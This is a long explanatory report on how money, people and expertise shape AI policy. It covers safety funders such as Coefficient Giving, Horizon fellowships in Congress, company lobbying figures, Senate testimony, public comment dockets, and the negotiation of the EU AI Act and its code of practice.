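Still, people inside the field describe many of the same habits. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The article also traces overlapping careers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.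 METR has hired from frontier companies, funders and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the criticism comes from within the network.

Training programmes help people move from the forums into paid jobs. The best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses and has begun making small grants to new projects.

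Many people work on recruiting others. *Now What?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes the usual reasoning that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. But the essay also points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the work itself.

### Who pays, and how many people work in the field

The safety network's money comes largely from Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, along with some money from other donors. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution,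 a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient supplied $400 million in 2025, somewhat more than the organisation's own figure. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, with $35 million; and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, with $30 million. On these figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the total, although some money may be counted twice.

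That share should fall in 2026, as the bulletin forecasts about $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Longview figure is extrapolated by doubling the growth of the first half of the year. If the OpenAI money arrives, one of the field's largest funders will depend on the value of a company that the field is supposed to scrutinise.

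*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, advocacy and related subjects. The author found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Commenters objected that the list leaves out many university researchers and others who work on safety outside safety organisations. The list also has smaller errors that inflate the total, such as including Apart Research twice. The total is therefore a rough count of people at known organisations. The field has since had another year of rapidly growing budgets.

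The ethics network relies on older foundations with wider interests. In October 2025 ten of them, including the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* reports a first round of $18 million in May 2026. Granted AI, a company that serves grant seekers, lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute among the initial grants.

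| Source of money | 2025 amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | Technical safety and security research, recruitment and training |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $60 million | AI safety grants |
| Humanity AI | $100 million, the yearly average of its pledge | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| All AI lobbying in Washington | $130 million | Lobbying by every side |

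The gap between the first and third rows is probably wider than it looks. Humanity AI had hardly started making grants in 2025, and much of its money will go to artists, teachers and workers' groups that belong to neither research community. But its members fund some ethics research outside the joint pledge. The table is not a direct measure of political strength, because most of Coefficient's money pays for research and training, while all of the $130 million in the last row went to lobbying.

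### Fellowships in Congress and the agencies

Congressional offices have few staff who understand AI, and outside organisations can pay for more. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, runs the fellowship with the closest ties to the safety network. Its fellows spend one or two years in a Senate office, a committee, a department or a think tank, and most specialise in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. A notice on Rutgers University's job board describes ten weeks of part-time training and salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Applicants need no policy experience.

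In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the programme controversial. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then preparing AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, had links to two companies with an interest in the legislation. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

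Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that a focus on existential danger would crowd out work on bias and privacy, and that licences would entrench the largest companies.

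Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals. He said Horizon neither screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor directs fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed to similar fellowships from TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Zwetsloot said Congress needs its own experts partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

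Politico found an August 2022 document that weakens this defence. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This wording fell short of a test of belief, but it probably affected who applied. Other fellowships exist, which shows that the practice is common but does not answer Stretton's objection to it.

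The commercial part of the charge is weaker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners". A fellow who promoted licensing would therefore have supported OpenAI's position against Anthropic's. Open Philanthropy also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, although Raji and others disputed this.

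Horizon's recorded funding has since become broader. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of it, or 39%. Two other large contributors, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manage money for donors whose names need not appear in such filings, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be higher. Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

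Think tanks provide another route into government, and Jason Matheny has moved between the two. He founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. He went on to lead RAND, a large research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That September he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, but he left in December. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

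### Industry's routes into government and universities

Companies and investors need fellowships less because they can hire former officials, and governments recruit their executives. In the second Trump administration, several people in charge of AI policy came from the industry. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a senior adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been an executive at the data company Scale AI. These posts are more senior than those of Horizon fellows, who usually work under a legislator's permanent staff.

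People also move from government to AI companies and advocacy groups. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That year Rishi Sunak, who had founded Britain's equivalent institute as prime minister, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for them. Former officials know how agencies reach decisions and whom to call, but they may also bring a regulator's habits into a company. Advocacy groups also want this knowledge of government. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

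Companies also recruit heavily from universities. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the newest models. Researchers who move to industry can lose control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Companies can therefore influence the evidence available to officials even without placing people in government.

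Companies also fund academics who stay at universities, including those who study ethics. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each agreed to put up to $10 million into research on fairness in AI, with the foundation choosing the projects. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million that year for an institute on AI ethics. Safety funders have since done something similar. Ahmed says their philanthropies helped create National Science Foundation grant pools of about $20 million. Such arrangements leave researchers free to reach their own conclusions but give donors a say in which subjects are funded.

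### Too many researchers, too few lobbyists

Some advocates think the safety network puts its people in the wrong jobs. In 2025 an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a ten-person group in Washington, estimated that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every person trying to persuade officials. The count came to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one.

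The advocate compiled these figures from the websites of relevant organisations and their employees' LinkedIn pages. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while people in government relations, communications and similar jobs counted as advocates. The advocate assigned managers and support staff to one of the two categories based on their organisation's main work. The count excluded government employees, most professors, everyone in technical alignment research and the advocate's own ten colleagues, who were about to lose their jobs because most of the network's large donors had refused to fund the group. Adding all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

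The argument for moving people is that a paper on AI policy can do little unless enough people carry its ideas to legislators. A crew of two builders would gain more from a third builder than from a surveyor, though a surveyor is useful to a crew of a thousand. In December 2024, the advocate met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and telling them this required no new research.

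The list of names behind the estimate is private, so outsiders cannot check how the advocate classified people, and the advocate, whose lobbying group has lost its funding, has an obvious interest in the conclusion. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* allows a rough comparison. Worldwide, the non-technical organisations it labels as research had 161 full-time equivalents and those it labels as advocacy had 79, about two to one. Many of the organisations under a third label, governance, also do research. Both counts therefore show more people in research than in advocacy, though the exact ratio depends on the labels.

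It is less clear that the balance is wrong. Research posts also give people the expertise that gets them invited to testify or hired by a committee, and the estimate leaves out everyone already inside government. American tax law also pushes donors towards research, because a private foundation faces a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. These points help explain why the network trains so many researchers, but they are weaker evidence that another hundred researchers would be more useful than another hundred advocates.

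### Whether a placed person changes a decision

Much of the evidence for the fellowships concerns fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two more fellows in the room. This shows that Horizon gets people into government and that their hosts value them, but not whether the fellows change policy.

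Evidence that fellows drafted legislation would come closer to proving their influence. Open Philanthropy expected fellows to take part in "drafting legislation", but Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had helped with the licensing plan, which Congress never enacted. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The offices have good reason to play down a fellow's part, because senators don't want to appear to be acting for a donor.

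The roadmap for AI policy that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 is a more revealing case, since three of the four had recently had Horizon fellows. Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. The fellows may have secured that section, but the senators might have included it anyway, because ChatGPT's success, the pause letter and months of Senate forums had already put the subject in front of every senator. The roadmap's focus on innovation at least suggests that fellows in the right offices could not dictate the result.

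Cause and effect are hard to separate because a senator who already plans an AI bill has the most reason to take an AI fellow. A fair test would compare the bills and amendments produced by offices that received fellows with those produced by offices that asked for one but did not get one.

Research on lobbyists has come closer to isolating the value of a connection. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge and skill had not suddenly changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator. But clients may be wrong about what access achieves, and the study did not measure whether the senators voted differently.

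The influence of senior appointees is easier to trace. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave Sacks a formal role by directing the Justice Department to consult his office about which laws to challenge and by having him help draft a proposal for federal preemption. But Trump had chosen an adviser who already agreed with him about light regulation, and might well have signed a similar order on someone else's advice.

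## Supplying officials with evidence and draft rules

Companies, universities and campaign groups more often try to influence AI policy by sending officials research, testifying at hearings, answering consultations or suggesting wording for rules than by placing people in government. Officials want much of this research and advice because they know less about the technology than the people they are supposed to regulate.

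### Why officials depend on outsiders

Regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because private employers pay more, as von Knebel notes in a brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Hiring more staff would solve only part of the problem, because often only a model's developers know what data it was trained on and how it behaved in internal tests. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Officials therefore tend to consult people who have built AI or invested in it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation* that these people often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate.

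Critics on opposite sides accept this description but draw different lessons from it. The AI Now Institute cites the testing agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with companies in 2024 as a sign that the government had let industry expertise lead. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues from the light-touch side that if agencies must ask large technology companies for guidance, rules written specially for AI will tend to protect those companies. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which courts already apply to new products.

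Dickinson's remedy does not remove the dependence, because judges also need expert witnesses, whom the parties usually pay, and lawsuits normally come after the harm. Other proposals would make officials less dependent. They include more technical staff in government, research money that does not come from companies, and binding rules on contacts between officials and industry. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* takes the idea of contact rules from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

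### The channels that experts name most often

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 about how companies influence American rules for general-purpose AI. The interviewees were AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four from Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most at the time.

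| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, hold dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research or supply its computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill and success | 7 |
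| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

A group can set the agenda without saying anything false. An ethics researcher complained in an interview that discussion of AI-written text and images kept attention away from police and military uses. A former congressional staff member said companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Company executives also tell officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or publish their own safety policies before a legislature has written any rules. A legislator may then try to improve the company's policy and never consider a different kind of rule.

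The interviewees mostly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic theory of regulatory capture, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors, and one of them thought it irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that companies had already captured US policy. That judgment depends on what the public interest requires, and the interviewees proposed 14 goals for regulation.

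The table counts the experts who mentioned each channel and doesn't measure how much the channel changes decisions. Only four experts mentioned donations, for instance, but the interviews took place before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections. Wei and colleagues had good reason to use interviews, since much of this influence is private, but company lobbyists might have described the same meetings differently.

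### Lobbying expenditure

Advocacy is the easiest channel to measure in money because US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying spending. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for lobbying spending between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table also includes Apple's figure, from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

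| Company | July–September 2026 | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $3.1 million | Tariffs, children's online safety, chip manufacturing |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, 6G networks |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's online safety, data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |

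The three AI companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight. Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two, so small differences between the amounts the companies report mean little.

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown quickly. The company first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Google alone regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News), while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby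 Nvidia in Washington*, 2026).

Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Its *Reeling from major lawsuit losses big tech injects huge sums into influence* (2026) counted 307 in the first quarter, 30 of whom worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

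Anthropic lobbies for export controls and safety standards, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, oversimplifies when he says all the money is on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute describes the lobbying better in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), where she says the companies want government support for their industry as much as they want to deter regulation. Lobbying totals don't show what the spending achieved, because they cover every subject a company raises in Washington and leave out state lobbying and research grants.

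### Testimony and the framing of the problem

Companies can use hearings to put their account of AI on the public record. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in keeping with American values. Leach also found that senators took up these ideas, and argues that the ideas left little room for present harms, such as automated scams against older people and pollution from data centres.

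The best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed both among the technology's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Leach's example of inevitability is weaker. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both men may have repeated a common expression. Leach also illustrates each idea with selected quotations and gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how far the ideas dominated 15 hours of discussion.

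Many witnesses, but not all, came from industry. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry witnesses, although there were 21 witnesses, and classes the safety advocate Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry. Bengio testified at the second hearing with Stuart Russell, another computer scientist who fears losing control of AI. Russell also helped spread the idea that AI could bring enormous benefits by valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

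A senator can accept a company's framing and still reject its preferred policy. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, but he wanted developers of advanced AI to obtain licences. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, had asked for "precision regulation", a much narrower policy that would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

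### Written comments and the theory of information capture

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule, and they often do so when they are only gathering ideas. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture holds that companies can exploit this procedure to gain control of a decision, by submitting so much technical material that officials and under-funded opponents cannot keep up.

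Researchers at the University of Washington tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI that led to a government response. A docket is the public file an agency opens on a proposed rule or request for information. The researchers removed short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract each citation, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

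Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also accounted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. It predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. The other predictions below follow from the published ratios.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Predicted citations at typical length |
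|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed argument to the associations that represent them. Businesses were no more likely than most other groups to cite their own work. Only 38 commenters, from every type of organisation except government, made more than half of all self-citations.

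These results count against the idea that businesses overwhelm officials with evidence in public comments. Adjusting for length could hide such an effect, because Wagner's theory is about sheer volume, but the unadjusted totals for research look similar. Businesses submitted more comments than any other group, yet they cited 748 research works whose authors' employers the researchers could check, compared with 1,302 for civil society organisations and 1,146 for universities.

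Citations are an imperfect measure of technical information. An engineer can describe a company's unpublished test results without citing anything, and the researchers excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions. The language model was also wrong about nearly a fifth of the passages it identified as citations. These errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some groups than for others.

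The study does not cover private lobbying. A company whose executives have already met the head of an agency has less need to persuade the agency's staff with cited evidence, so a comment with few citations may come from a powerful company. Counting citations also cannot detect a test result that a company never submitted. Nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews raised the withholding or selective release of information, while only one raised information overload.

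A well-documented comment does not necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their proposals, perhaps to protect the rule against a later lawsuit. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that US officials used the 326 comments they received in 2024 about open-weight models. Individuals sent 74% of those comments and companies 9%. A study that excludes short submissions, as Tran and colleagues' does, therefore describes the organised participants much better than the public.

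### Draft rules and voluntary standards

Some outsiders help write rules as well as supplying evidence. In California, an organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which often means helping to draft it. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored SB 1047. Companies can also write their own standards and persuade governments that these are enough.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety and privacy techniques to avoid or change the law. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing programs undermined copyright law. Avoidance means designing a product so that an existing law no longer applies or is harder to enforce. For example, a company that trains a model on artificial customer records can argue that it needs no one's consent because the records describe no real people.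 Change means influencing future law, and Yew and Judge think companies now use both lobbyists and safety research to do this.

Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of such tests was "nascent" and that officials should help to develop it. In response to SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic said this immaturity was a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early. Yet both companies relied on these tests in their own safety policies, where they promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability. Yew and Judge see a loop in which testing is rigorous enough to justify voluntary promises but too immature to justify binding rules.

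The two positions are compatible, since a test can be good enough to prompt caution but too imprecise to decide whether a company has broken the law. Yew and Judge show that safety work can help a company resist regulation, but not that legislators held back because of it. They also do not say that the techniques fail or that the companies are insincere. Anthropic has changed its position and now asks for compulsory testing. A sympathetic reader will conclude that the company meant what it said about timing, while a critic will note that it operated for two more years without such a law.

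Governments still accept voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. According to Infobae, President Trump called the pact "morally binding". That description leaves unclear what happens to a company that breaks the pact.

Voluntary standards can also become law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks like those several had already adopted by choice. Compliance is easier for companies that already have one, and a former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large firms may want their existing practices in law so that competitors must match them. Unlike a voluntary promise, the law also lets the state punish a company that ignores its own framework.

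### Experts and consultations in the European Union

Election money matters less in Brussels, where the officials who draft laws at the European Commission do not run for office. The Commission began its work on AI in 2018 by asking a group of 52 experts for principles. Many came from industry, and the rest included academics and campaigners. One member was Jaan Tallinn, the safety network's funder. Another, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped to draft "red lines" for uses that Europe should never allow, such as governments scoring citizens' behaviour. He later wrote that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase, and the group's 2019 guidelines used only the phrase "critical concerns". Five years later, the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, still banned social scoring.

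A public consultation followed in 2020. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) studied 505 submissions from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and others. Every type of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some compulsory requirements. Businesses wanted laxer rules than the rest, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. Companies also had better access to senior officials. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that found 77% of high-level Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

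In its response to the draft act, Google argued that privacy techniques would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. It also asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the law. Yew and Judge say that legislators granted this exemption, but the final version is narrower than Google's request. It does not cover open-source systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, or in uses that the act bans or requires companies to disclose.

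### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, so it barely addressed general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the pause letter, urged legislators to cover such models. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and dozens of other experts published a brief urging the same. The safety and ethics networks thus agreed on this point weeks after their public quarrel over the pause letter.

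OpenAI wanted a lighter approach. Time magazine later revealed that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament's 2023 text did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but it gave their developers separate duties. These were less than OpenAI's critics wanted but more than the Commission had first proposed.

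The strongest resistance then came through national governments. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, helped found Mistral and lobbied for changes that would spare it from the new requirements. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently cited O as an example of people moving between government and industry.

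The three governments did not get their main request, because the agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, including a policy on copyright and a public summary of training data. Developers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" if their models are especially capable, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Few models had passed that threshold at the time. Developers of open models below it are exempt from some of the paperwork, so companies such as Mistral gained something. A few weeks after governments endorsed the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended lighter rules as a way to protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

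### The code of practice

The act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code have a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the drafting in September 2024. Independent experts led four working groups and revised the text after each round of comments. Bengio, a leading member of the safety network, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs.

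Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could consider. The final code that July still required companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Ethics researchers who fear that talk of catastrophe displaces present harms can cite the demotion of discrimination as an example. But it may also have happened because companies wanted a shorter list, or because the act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler programs can discriminate.

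| Request | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose models | Safety and ethics networks | Accepted, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Do not treat these models as high-risk in themselves | OpenAI and other developers | Accepted |
| Replace binding rules with codes of conduct | France, Germany and Italy | Rejected, though a code supplies the details |
| Exempt open-source AI | Google and open-weight advocates | Accepted in part |
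| Ban live facial recognition in public | Ethics network and civil liberties groups | Accepted in part, with exceptions for police |
| Have outsiders test the riskiest models | Safety network | Included in the code, with exceptions |
| Make companies assess the risk of discrimination | Ethics network | Compulsory in early drafts of the code, optional from the third |

Even when the final text matches a group's request, the request may not have caused the match, because several groups often wanted the same clause and some legislators already agreed with them. Rejected requests are more informative. Three of the EU's largest governments could not remove binding rules for general-purpose models, which suggests that support from a national company and its government has limited effect.

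OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Lobbying over the wider law continued. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Verfassungsblog (2025) asked whether the Commission was following an American agenda, because the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris. The Commission must have planned the withdrawal before the speech, although American officials and companies had made similar complaints for months. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main obligations. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, but left the main duties for general-purpose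 models in force.

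## Employee protest and open letters

The people who build AI systems can influence policy by putting pressure on their employers, who depend on their work. Outside campaigners have little to withhold from a company. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Michael Trazzi says he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week because a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

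Employees can also refuse a task, leave for a competitor, or tell colleagues and journalists about a plan before the company announces it. Transformer credits safety researchers at frontier companies with winning large amounts of computing power for their work. It also reports a worry that companies could use this research to look responsible while they build ever more powerful models.

### Belfield's conditions for success

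In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and explained their results in two ways. AI researchers can act as an epistemic community because they are experts whom governments consult. They are also workers whom companies find hard to replace.

Belfield took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments:

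- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and anticipate what they will do.
- The issue concerns technical systems and has respected data, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act early, or while officials still treat the issue as a technical one.
- The experts are credible and more united than their opponents.

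Belfield thought all five favoured AI researchers in 2020, but expected their influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject more partisan. Experts had only partial success in the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without human help. Campaigners helped put the weapons on the agenda of an international arms control forum in 2013, and some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that began circulating in 2015. No ban followed, and one obstacle was the lack of figures on the weapons' harm, because armies had yet to use them.

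As workers, AI researchers have bargaining power if a failure to agree would cost their employer more than it would cost them. Belfield applied five conditions from research on labour relations:

| Condition | Belfield's judgment in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The company's product | Favourable: online services need constant maintenance, and companies that serve the public fear bad publicity |
| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can say |
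| The technology of production | Favourable: the company depends on skilled staff and cannot run on a skeleton crew |
| Economic conditions | Favourable: demand for AI specialists exceeds supply |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly favourable: several workers had publicly resigned on principle |

Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

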